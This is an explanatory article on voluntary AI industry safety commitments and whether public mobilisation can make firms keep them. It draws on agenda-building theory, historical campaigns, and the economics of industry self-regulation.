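# Public mobilisation to support voluntary industry safety commitments

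## What voluntary safety commitments are and why anyone seeks public support for them

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would let the US government assess its new AI models before releasing them to the public. No law required it to do this. President Trump had signed an executive order that week which, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, requests but does not require that developers take part in such a review.

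A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to take safety measures that no law requires. AI developers have made many since 2023. Governments have often asked for these commitments, announced them, and presented them to the public as a reason for trust. Seeking public support for such commitments predates AI. In 1933 the US government asked shoppers to favour employers who had signed voluntary agreements on wages and hours. No regulator can punish a company merely for breaking such a promise, so those who make and broker the promises have an interest in finding public support for them.

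It matters a good deal whether voluntary safety commitments win public support. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. It includes developers' voluntary commitments on the ground that they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems, but judges their design the weakest of the six. Some of what developers promised has since become a legal duty, so the claim about what is in operation needs qualifying.

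The clearest example is the safety framework, a developer's published document setting out how it will test its AI models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. In most frameworks, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests for it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the developer tightens security and adds safeguards, and holds the model back if the safeguards are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve contained safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

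California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, now requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to write, publish and comply with such a framework. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify what they report. The title of Ziosi (2026), *Trust but Verify*, sums up this approach, which New York and Illinois have since imitated. Publishing a framework is therefore compulsory in California, but companies still choose much of what goes into it. This roughly fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that the more demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law. The same commitment in a framework can be voluntary in one state or year and legally required in another.

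### Who makes the promise, and to whom

A firm can make a safety commitment on its own. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. It also promised not to release any third-level model until thorough testing had found no risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

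Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described these commitments as rules the company was "unilaterally adopting" and added that it would like every frontier developer to adopt similar ones. A company that sets its own rules can also change or drop them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. Revisions don't prove bad faith, and Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy as it learned. But anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments first needs to know which version was in force at the time.

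Competition is the other difficulty with promising alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) pointed out that any leading developer could slow down tomorrow. But rivalry has driven much of the progress in AI, and a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, the promise was news partly because Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. A joint industry promise, in which competitors adopt one text, is meant to spread the disadvantage among them, but the least willing signatory has to be able to accept the wording.

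When a company makes a promise to a government, the government has standing to ask whether the company has kept it, and sometimes has the means to check. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently provided models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could examine the underlying models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

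A government that relies on voluntary commitments may have to wait for companies to keep them. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

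### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The best-known commitments were promises that companies made jointly in front of a government. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce the first set. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the government's fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

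The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text, which contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack new models before release, a practice known as red-teaming. These testers would check whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, cause social harms such as bias, or copy itself. The companies also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments.

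On security, the companies promised to guard the unreleased "weights" of their models, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. On trust, they promised to give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do, and prioritise research into bias and privacy. The fourth trust promise, to build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, is hardly a safety measure.

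Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they did not cover the systems people were using that summer, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

That clause made the promises a placeholder for regulation. The Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability), the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The clause does not address what happens if the regulations do not arrive and the administration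 that negotiated the commitments leaves office. Read literally, the promises then continue indefinitely, with nobody in particular responsible for holding the companies to them.

The second group signed almost the same text. One change in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* made the promises about particular models apply to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model the promises covered.

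Anthropic published its policy a week later, on 19 September 2023. It noted in remarks for the Bletchley summit that it was the first major AI company to do so, though the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Such policies became a common obligation on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French developers as well as the large American ones.

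Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The terms, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), go further than those of 2023. A company must define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and state what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. It must also report publicly on how it is meeting these commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

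Four more companies joined later, so by December 2025 twenty had promised a framework, but METR could find only twelve. Four of those, from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, contained no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had promised in the Seoul text to stop in the extreme case. The latest American step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described as a formal turn to industry self-regulation.

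### What supporters can ask of the public

Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treats a company as accountable only if outsiders can observe its conduct, it has to justify that conduct to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. A regulator enforces these conditions when the company has a legal duty. When the commitment is voluntary, this work is left to anyone willing to do it. The public can do some of it, depending on what people are asked to do.

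The least demanding request is for approval. People hear that companies have promised something, and they think better of the companies, or of the government that obtained the promise. The White House put the promises about labelling and public reporting under the heading of earning the public's trust, and gave public confidence in AI as one of the reasons for red-teaming. Approval takes no effort from citizens, so it puts little pressure on a firm unless the firm believes that people could withdraw it and that doing so would have consequences.

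Public support has an effect when people change what they buy, where they work or how they vote. A customer can move to the developer with the better record, and an engineer can refuse a job or leave one. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of AI's danger to humanity, and within days the heads of several leading developers were calling for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times reported the events in that order, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The episode does show that one employee's departure can become national news, unlike one customer's. Changing jobs or products in this way requires people to give something up, perhaps a higher salary or a better product, and it works only if they can tell which companies deserve the reward.

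Watching whether companies keep their promises takes outside help. The 2023 commitments included rewards for outsiders who find faults in models, and Anthropic's first policy gave users a way to report harmful outputs. But a fault in a model, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, is different from a broken promise. To find a broken promise, someone has to compare what the company did with what it had undertaken to do in the version then in force, and much of what it did happened out of public view. Members of the public cannot see, for example, how well a developer guards its model weights. Published test reports help. Including outsiders in the checking would also help, but on that point the Seoul signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", the public and other outside parties take part.

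### Mobilisation and its neighbours

In public mobilisation, leaders settle on a policy and then seek the public support they need to carry it out. Advertising can look very similar, since a reputation for safety also sells products, but its purpose is different. A company that urges people to buy its chatbot because it is safe is advertising, whereas a government mobilises people when it urges them to buy only from companies that have signed a safety code, so that other companies will sign too.

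Lobbying is aimed at officials. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter on slowing AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they wanted the US government to provide the tools for a slowdown if one proved necessary. Although the letter was public, the signatories did not need its readers to act. A campaign for binding law does need the public, but unlike a campaign for voluntary promises, it needs them to press for rules that hold whether or not a company agrees to them. Team Human, a movement that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced to readers in October 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

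The same people often do several of these things at once. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules on advanced AI while pointing to their own companies' voluntary pauses. Listeners could take the pauses as evidence that the leaders meant what they said, or that the companies were managing well enough without a law.

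Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. This objection would be much weaker if public support changed how companies behave, and stronger if it only made them look better while legislators turned to other things. Most people may also never hear of the commitments, in which case neither effect could be large. An evaluation of any appeal for public support therefore needs to establish whether it reaches the public, whether it changes what companies do, and whether it helps or hinders legislation.

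## How an issue moves from decision makers to the public

Officials and citizens can attend to only a few problems at a time, so most never get serious attention. Political scientists call the competition for this attention agenda building. In *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976) describe three routes an issue can take. In one of them, the mobilisation model, the issue moves from decision makers to the public. They were writing about governments, chiefs and citizens' groups, not companies making promises about their own conduct, so the theory must be adapted somewhat to fit AI developers.

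### Two agendas and three routes

The formal agenda consists of the issues that decision makers have accepted for serious consideration. It includes a bill in committee or a treaty that a cabinet is discussing, even if no voter has heard of either. The public agenda is harder to get onto. An issue must be widely known, and many people must think that it requires action and is a proper concern of government.

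An issue can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Millions of people may follow a film star's divorce without wanting anyone to act. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has heard of AI, but may have no view on whether its developer should test whether it can help with biological weapons, or on whether the government should be involved.

In the outside initiative model, a group with little access to decision makers has to win public attention first, because officials would otherwise ignore it. In the mobilisation model, political leaders have already put the issue on the formal agenda, and they take it to the public because they need its support to carry out the policy. In the inside access model, leaders or people close to them seek a decision directly. They don't need public involvement and prefer to avoid it, since a wider audience might bring in opponents.

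Cobb, Ross and Ross divide each route into four stages. In initiation, someone raises an issue. In specification, the general concern becomes particular demands. In expansion, the issue spreads to more groups, and in entrance it reaches the agenda its promoters were aiming for.

| Stage | Outside initiative model | Mobilisation model | Inside access model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A group outside government voices a grievance | Leaders announce a policy, often after settling it among themselves | Officials, or a group close to them, raise a proposal |
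| Specification | The group turns its grievance into particular demands | Leaders spell out what they want people to do | The proposers work out the details with decision makers |
| Expansion | The group draws in others until the issue is widely known | Leaders carry the issue to the groups whose help they need | The proposers approach a few useful allies and keep the public out |
| Entrance | The issue moves from the public agenda to the formal agenda | The issue moves from the formal agenda to the public agenda | The issue reaches the formal agenda and goes no further |

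The stages are a way of analysing an issue and need not happen in order. Cobb, Ross and Ross note that a group may try for entrance before it has expanded the issue at all, although it will usually fail. Even after entrance, officials can reject the proposed remedy for a grievance or adopt a version that its first promoters dislike.

"Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process" proposes that the outside route is most common in fairly equal societies, mobilisation where leaders are socially distant from their followers, and inside access where wealth and status are concentrated in few hands. All three can occur in one country, and an issue can change routes. The White House commitments of 2023 began as private talks between officials and a few companies, which looks like inside access, and moved closer to mobilisation when the president presented them to the country.

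### Why leaders who have already decided still need the public

A government can often carry out a decision without voluntary cooperation. It can raise a tax, for example, by passing a law and punishing people who don't pay. Mobilisation is for policies that work only if large numbers of people cooperate voluntarily, because forcing them would be inappropriate, impractical or too expensive. In family planning, a ministry can open clinics, but couples decide whether to visit them, and no ordinary government could afford to supervise those decisions even if its citizens would accept the supervision.

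Cobb, Ross and Ross follow one case, the Arusha Declaration of February 1967, through several stages. In the declaration, written mainly by President Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's ruling party committed the country to socialism and self-reliance. The party leadership adopted the text and the government nationalised the banks within days, so the declaration was official policy before most Tanzanians had heard of it. Initiation normally happens this way in the model, with the public first learning of an issue through an announcement, although the government may have argued about it for a long time.

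The government could nationalise banks on its own, but self-reliance in the countryside required farmers to live and work differently, and the declaration was too general to guide them. Nyerere supplied the details later that year in two policy papers, one on schools and one on rural development. In the second, he asked farming families to form villages and work some of the land in common. This was the specification stage. If leaders skip it, people may support the goal without knowing what to do.

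In an earlier book, however, Roger Cobb and Charles Elder argued that an issue spreads more easily when its promoters define it loosely and avoid technicalities. Self-reliance is easy to support, but a farmer may object once he learns that it means leaving his house and plot. A leader who wants people to act has to be precise, and every added detail gives someone a reason to object. AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because people who readily support "safety" will find the thresholds in a safety framework hard even to read.

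### The order in which an issue finds its audiences

Cobb, Ross and Ross, following Cobb and Elder, describe an issue as expanding through four audiences, each larger and less interested than the one before. The first, the identification group, consists of people who see the promoters' interests as their own and need little persuasion to join in. In Tanzania this group was mainly the ruling party, whose local branches could carry the message to most of the country.

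Attention groups are organisations that care about particular subjects and become active when one of those subjects comes up. On birth control, for example, they include doctors' associations and churches. They already have members, money and a habit of speaking in public, so a leader who wins them over gains a second campaign without having to fund it, while one who provokes them faces an organised opponent.

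The attentive public is the informed minority that follows public affairs and passes its opinions on to people who haven't read about the issue. Its members belong to no particular camp. The general public comes last, and it usually takes notice only when the issue has become simple, dramatic or obviously relevant to daily life. In the mobilisation model, entrance means reaching the general public, because the policy needs ordinary people to comply.

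By that measure the Arusha campaign did well. Supporters marched across the country in favour of the declaration, and Nyerere joined them, walking more than a hundred miles. But although the declaration had reached the public agenda, only a minority of farming families had moved to the villages by 1973, and the government made village life compulsory. Over the next few years it relocated millions of people, many of them by force. Cobb, Ross and Ross, who were writing during this period, explain that leaders mobilise the public because coercion takes too many resources. Leaders can revise that judgement if too few people volunteer.

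### Why campaigns fail

Birth control campaigns offer useful comparisons because governments in very different countries were asking people for much the same thing. Gayl Ness and Hirofumi Ando studied Malaysia and the Philippines. Malaysia passed a family planning law in 1966 and set up a national board to run the programme. In the Philippines, the Catholic Church opposed artificial contraception and had a priest in nearly every town, and the government did not commit to an official population policy until the end of the decade. A hostile attention group of that size can stop an issue before it reaches the public, or delay leaders from announcing it.

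India had a national family planning programme from 1952, and Pakistan launched a large one in 1965 with the personal backing of its president, Ayub Khan. Neither met opposition as well organised as the Philippine church, but the benefit they offered was remote. Slower population growth might make the country richer in a generation. A couple deciding whether to have another child was more likely to think about who would work the land and look after them in old age, and many expected the child to do so.

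Surveys in the 1960s repeatedly found that many people in poor countries approved of family planning but did not practise it. Demographers called this the KAP gap, after the knowledge, attitudes and practice that the surveys asked about. The gap is a measured example of Cobb, Ross and Ross's more general observation that leaders may win applause and nothing else. Citizens can approve without doing anything, and a leader who mistakes approval for compliance will call the campaign a success too early.

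Officials can also support a policy without acting on it. Cobb, Ross and Ross point out that an issue that has reached the national public may then have to compete for a place on local agendas. In India the central government paid for family planning, but the states ran the clinics, and a state or district that gave the programme low priority could weaken it through neglect without ever opposing it. Within months of the article's publication, India also turned to coercion. Officials working to quotas oversaw about eight million sterilisations in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or force, and anger over this contributed to the government's defeat at the next election.

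None of these programmes shows clearly whether the message failed to reach people or reached them and failed to persuade. It is easier to tell with a six-month campaign in Cincinnati, Ohio, because researchers surveyed the city before and after. The campaign began in 1947 and aimed to teach residents about the United Nations. Citizens' groups ran it rather than the government, but the United States had joined the UN two years earlier, so the policy was already settled and the remaining task was to get the public to understand and support it.

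In an early post-war survey, one-third of Americans could not say what the UN was for, even in terms as general as working for peace, according to an account by Sylvia Eberhart that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. The UN was then more than a year old, and press and radio had given it almost unlimited attention.

According to *Report on an Educational Campaign* (Star and Hughes, 1950), the National Opinion Research Center first surveyed Cincinnati and found that people who were already interested in the UN welcomed information about it, even if they knew little. People who knew a good deal but weren't interested paid little attention. The interested also tended to favour the UN already, so the people who were easiest to reach least needed persuading. The researchers therefore advised the organisers to concentrate on the groups that most needed informing, and to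 find ways of interesting them.

The organisers produced a great deal of material, which Star and Hughes call ingenious, but the second survey, taken as soon as the campaign ended, showed that the campaign had reached few of its intended audience. Leaflets about the Security Council gave a shop worker in Ohio nothing to do and no obvious reason to care. Star and Hughes concluded that information spreads only when it is "functional", meaning that ordinary people can see how it affects their own lives.

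Cobb, Ross and Ross slightly overstate the case when they cite Cincinnati as a campaign that virtually nobody noticed. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) returned to the same findings in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* and stressed that some residents did notice. These residents were mostly better educated, younger and male, while older and less educated people ignored almost the whole campaign. It reached only part of the attentive public. People planning an appeal who conclude that nobody listened may add more publicity, which may reach the same people again.

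Tichenor and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis, now known as the knowledge gap. As the media carry more news about a public issue, educated people learn about it faster than others, so the gap between them grows. Educated people read more easily, already know something about the subject, and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. Public affairs news also lacked the constant repetition, common in advertising, that helps less educated people learn.

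Their most striking figures come from national polls that asked whether people expected a human to reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected this rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent. Among those who had left school after the elementary grades, it reached only 38 per cent, even though space travel was widely discussed during those sixteen years. The polls did not measure what people had read or watched, so the media's role is an inference.

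During a newspaper strike in 1959, a researcher gave an eleven-question test on current events in a town whose papers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby town whose paper was still appearing. In the town with a newspaper, college-educated people answered about one more question correctly than those with a high school education, compared with a difference of less than half a question in the town without one. The towns were not alike to begin with, and Tichenor and colleagues treat the result as tentative, but it fits the idea that news mainly informs people who are already well informed.

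Mass campaigns can change behaviour. A study summarised by the Communication Initiative pooled the results of American media health campaigns on subjects such as diet, dental care and breast screening, and found that they changed the behaviour of about 8 per cent of people in the short term. Health campaigns promote a specific action with a personal benefit, which is roughly what Star and Hughes recommended. Even so, 8 per cent is close to failure for a leader who needs most of a population to comply.

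### What later research corrects

In each model in the 1976 account, somebody raises a problem, works out a demand and then promotes it. John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), found a less orderly process in which problems, proposals and political moods develop separately. Specialists may keep a proposal ready for years while they wait for a problem to attach it to. The proposal advances when a new administration or a crisis briefly opens what Kingdon called a policy window. Specification can therefore come before initiation. Promoters who miss the window may have to wait a long time for the next one, even if they have prepared their audiences well.

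Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), added that it matters whether an issue spreads through enthusiasm or criticism. After the Second World War, enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power led Congress to leave the subject to a small circle of officials and specialists who wanted the industry to grow. Critics later took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, and the circle lost control. Cobb, Ross and Ross treat expansion mostly as the promoters' work, but Baumgartner and Jones show how other people can take over an issue once it has spread, describe it differently and carry it to institutions its promoters would have avoided.

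Some issues reach everybody without a campaign. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is a study of what political scientists call focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policy makers and the public also learn of it at practically the same time. This upsets the order on which mobilisation depends, because leaders have had no chance to settle a policy or choose how the problem is first described to the public.

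The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one in August 1990. But a disaster alone doesn't have this effect, and the groups that gain most from one are those already prepared for it. Birkland found that earthquakes had more effect on American policy than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of experts had proposals ready on earthquakes and there was no comparable community for hurricanes.

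A serious accident caused by an AI model would probably count as a focusing event. A developer's announcement that it will publish a safety framework would not, because nothing has happened to anyone. Promoters of voluntary commitments therefore usually have to take the slow route through the audiences and offer a benefit as remote as the ones family planning officials offered, since the public sees nothing if the commitment works.

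### When a company is the initiator

If a chief executive takes the president's place in the mobilisation model, the company's board adopts a safety policy, the company announces it, and its executives then seek public support. The sequence is the same as in Tanzania, but the Arusha Declaration was policy for a whole country, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound only Anthropic.

A board has something like a formal agenda, but each company has its own. An issue can be settled policy at one developer while its rivals have never discussed it. So unlike Nyerere, a company has competitors in its audience, who can ignore the policy, copy it or announce a weaker one under a similar name.

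The model may still apply to company boards, which the public cannot vote out, because the leaders in its examples weren't acting out of fear of losing an election. Ayub Khan took power in a coup, Tanzania had one legal party, and Cobb, Ross and Ross also drew on a study of Tswana chiefs in southern Africa who introduced new customs to their people. These leaders went to the public because they couldn't carry out their policies by themselves.

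The mobilisation model fits voluntary safety commitments worst in one respect: a company can test its own models or delay a release without the public's help. In the 1976 cases, the public had to comply, so approval without action meant that the policy had failed. A voluntary safety commitment instead requires the company to comply, and public approval may be all it wanted. Its promise can be popular and high on the public agenda while its conduct stays the same. Success should therefore be measured by what the company does rather than by public awareness.

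A few commitments resemble the original cases. Labels on AI-generated pictures are useful only if people look for them, and fault-reporting schemes need people to report faults. For most other commitments, the public's role is to give the firm a reason to comply, by rewarding it or threatening to withdraw something it values.

The model fits better when a government does the mobilising and needs to persuade companies. Officials who cannot get a law through the legislature, or don't want one, are in the position Cobb, Ross and Ross described, because they need voluntary compliance and have ruled out force. But only twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025, few enough for a minister to contact directly. A public appeal makes sense only if public opinion adds pressure that direct contact does not.

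The same series of audiences applies to voluntary safety commitments, though their promoters may not need to reach the general public. A birth control campaign that stops at the attentive public has failed, but a safety commitment might be reasonably secure if a few hundred researchers, journalists, investors and employees read the policy closely and made trouble for the company when it broke it. Similarly, a change in behaviour among 8 per cent of people would do little for a national villages policy, but losing 8 per cent of its customers would matter to a firm.

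Unlike most promoters, the heads of the large AI developers can already get a meeting with ministers, so the inside access model predicts that they would keep quiet. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whose work Cobb, Ross and Ross cite, argued in 1960 that the side losing a private dispute has the most reason to widen it. An executive who appeals to the public may be losing a private argument with rivals or officials, but may equally want a good reputation, and an observer can't tell which from the appeal alone.

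Silence can also benefit a company. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power helped keep the issue off Gary's agenda, so the company had little need to say anything. Theories about how issues gain attention can miss this kind of influence because it leaves no campaign to study.

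The definition of the public agenda creates a last difficulty, because an issue is on it only when people think it is a proper concern of government. A company that promotes a voluntary commitment is often suggesting that it can handle the matter itself. People who believe the company may stop wanting the government to act, and the issue then drops off the public agenda. But if the company convinces them that the danger is grave, they have good reason to ask for more than a voluntary commitment.

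## When a firm has reason to keep a voluntary promise

A company can win approval for a safety promise when it announces it, but most of the cost of keeping the promise comes later. Whether the company keeps it depends partly on its rivals, because customers, investors and officials often judge an industry as a whole. When news broke in 2006 that some American spinach was contaminated, sales of all salad products fell, including those of firms whose spinach was clean.

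Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare an industry's shared reputation to a common pasture or fishery, because every firm draws on it and any firm can damage it. Part of their evidence is earlier research on share prices, which found that a recall by one drug company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

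### Free-riding

A firm that does nothing to earn its industry's good name still benefits from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spends 10 on safety and that this improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 30, shared equally among ten firms. The industry gains 20 overall, but the firm that paid gets back only 3. Each firm does best if the other nine pay and it does not. Economists call this free-riding, and if every firm reasons this way, none spends the money.

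A very large firm may be an exception. If it received half of the benefit, it would get back 15 for the 10 it paid, so it would pay even if nobody else did. But its small rivals would still have no reason to join in.

A common code does not remove the problem. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two further difficulties, both familiar to economists from insurance. One is adverse selection, in which the firms with most to hide have a strong reason to join because membership makes them look like everyone else. The other is moral hazard, in which firms join and then make less effort because nobody is checking.

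Jennifer Nash points out in her work on environmental codes that firms can also benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining. An association that imposes a demanding code therefore risks losing members. Nash found that associations took this risk only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Public distrust can prompt such a programme, but members may lose interest once the distrust fades.

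### Benefits reserved for members

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash proposed a remedy based on the economics of clubs. A golf club can charge a fee because it keeps non-members off the course. Similarly, an industry programme can ask firms to do something expensive if it gives them a benefit that outsiders do not get, usually a name or label that buyers, neighbours and officials recognise. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash call such voluntary programmes "environmental clubs" in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*.

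A label gives firms a reason to join a club, but not to keep their commitments afterwards. Potoski and Prakash therefore argued that a club also needs some combination of outside audits, published results and penalties. Otherwise, members that neglect their commitments still benefit from the reputation earned by the best members, and the free-riding that the club was meant to stop recurs among its members.

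ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that firms can claim only after an outside auditor has certified them. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado reviewed the research in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). They judged two comparisons of certified and uncertified plants to be the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Michael Toffel. Both found that certified plants cut pollution by more. The auditors' findings were not public, so the audits may have worked without direct help from public opinion. But another study they reviewed found no link between certification and lower emissions.

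A club also has to choose between breadth, the share of an industry that joins, and depth, how far the programme goes beyond existing law. If the standard is easy to meet, nearly every firm joins and buyers learn very little from the label. Raising the standard makes the label worth more but puts off firms that would find it expensive to comply.

The 2024 Seoul commitments were weak as a club because the companies for which METR could find no safety framework could still call themselves signatories.

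### A condition for keeping a promise

The incentives described so far fit into a simple inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real company. A firm that cares only about money keeps its promise when

c ≤ d(R + qL)

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, and d is the chance that someone discovers a breach. R is what the firm loses through public reaction if that happens, such as customers or staff. The chance that discovery leads to a binding rule is q, and L is what that rule would cost the firm. The right-hand side is therefore the firm's expected loss from breaking the promise.

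Let c = 10, R = 20, q = 0.1 and L = 100. A firm that is caught then loses 20 from the public reaction and, on average, another 10 from the threat of a rule (a one-in-ten chance of losing 100), for an average loss of 30.

| Case | d | R | q | d(R + qL) | What the firm does (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | 6 | Breaks the promise |
| Discovery much more likely | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 15 | Keeps it |
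| Public reaction doubles | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 | Breaks even |
| Discovery twice as likely | 0.4 | 20 | 0.1 | 12 | Keeps it |
| Rule three times as likely | 0.2 | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | Breaks even |

Doubling the chance of discovery, d, gives the firm reason to keep its promise, while doubling the loss from public anger, R, only makes it indifferent, because d multiplies both of the firm's losses and R is just one of them. If outsiders would discover only one breach in twenty, R would have to be 190, more than nine times its starting value, for the firm to break even. A campaign that makes people care more about AI safety may therefore achieve little if nobody can tell which developers are keeping their promises.

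The term qL represents regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary measures fail. A small chance of an expensive rule can matter as much as a lot of bad publicity. But free-riding affects this term too, because a rule usually binds the whole industry. q is therefore only the extra chance of a rule that this firm's own breach creates. If a rival's misconduct is likely to bring in the law anyway, the firm has little to gain by keeping its promise.

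L can even be negative. A developer that already tests its models carefully would pay little to comply with a law requiring such tests, and might gain if the law forced cheaper competitors to run them too. The threat of legislation doesn't pressure such a firm to keep its promise, and the firm may well ask for the law.

The condition leaves out several important reasons to keep a promise. Some executives believe the danger they have promised to guard against is real, and will keep the promise even when breaking it would be profitable. Employees may insist on keeping it. The firm may also fear the accident itself, apart from what the public or the government would do afterwards.

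The calculation also leaves out competitors' conduct, which can determine whether the firm complies by changing c. Delaying a model for three months costs little if every rival delays too, and perhaps a great deal if none does. Suppose c is 10 when rivals keep their promises and 25 when they break them. With d at 0.5, the expected loss from a breach is 15, so the firm keeps its promise only if its rivals keep theirs.

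Finally, the condition treats the promise as fixed. A company can lower d by publishing less about its tests, or by wording the promise so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. It can also replace an inconvenient commitment with an easier one before the original falls due.

### What a regulator changes

The condition treats public reaction and regulatory threat as separate numbers to be added together. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, show that each can change how the other works. Their mathematical model combines private regulation (rules firms set for themselves beyond what the law requires) with private politics (direct pressure on a firm through protests, boycotts or public ratings).

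The model has three players: a firm, a regulator and an activist group. They move in no fixed order, and each can act or wait at any moment. The firm can adopt private regulation and the regulator can impose a public rule, and either step ends the game. The activist group can start a boycott, which is costly for both the group and the firm, and can call the boycott off, but it cannot end the game.

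The firm would most like to do nothing, but it prefers private regulation to a public rule, which would bring inspections and paperwork. The regulator also prefers private regulation, because administering a public rule costs money, but it would rather impose a rule than leave things as they are. The activist is equally happy with either kind of regulation.

Without an activist, a regulator that expects the firm to act soon will wait to save money. But if the firm knows that the regulator will wait, it does nothing, which gives the regulator reason to step in after all. So in the only equilibrium, each side acts at an unpredictable time. As long as neither has acted, each side's chance of acting stays constant from moment to moment, at a level that leaves the other just willing to wait.

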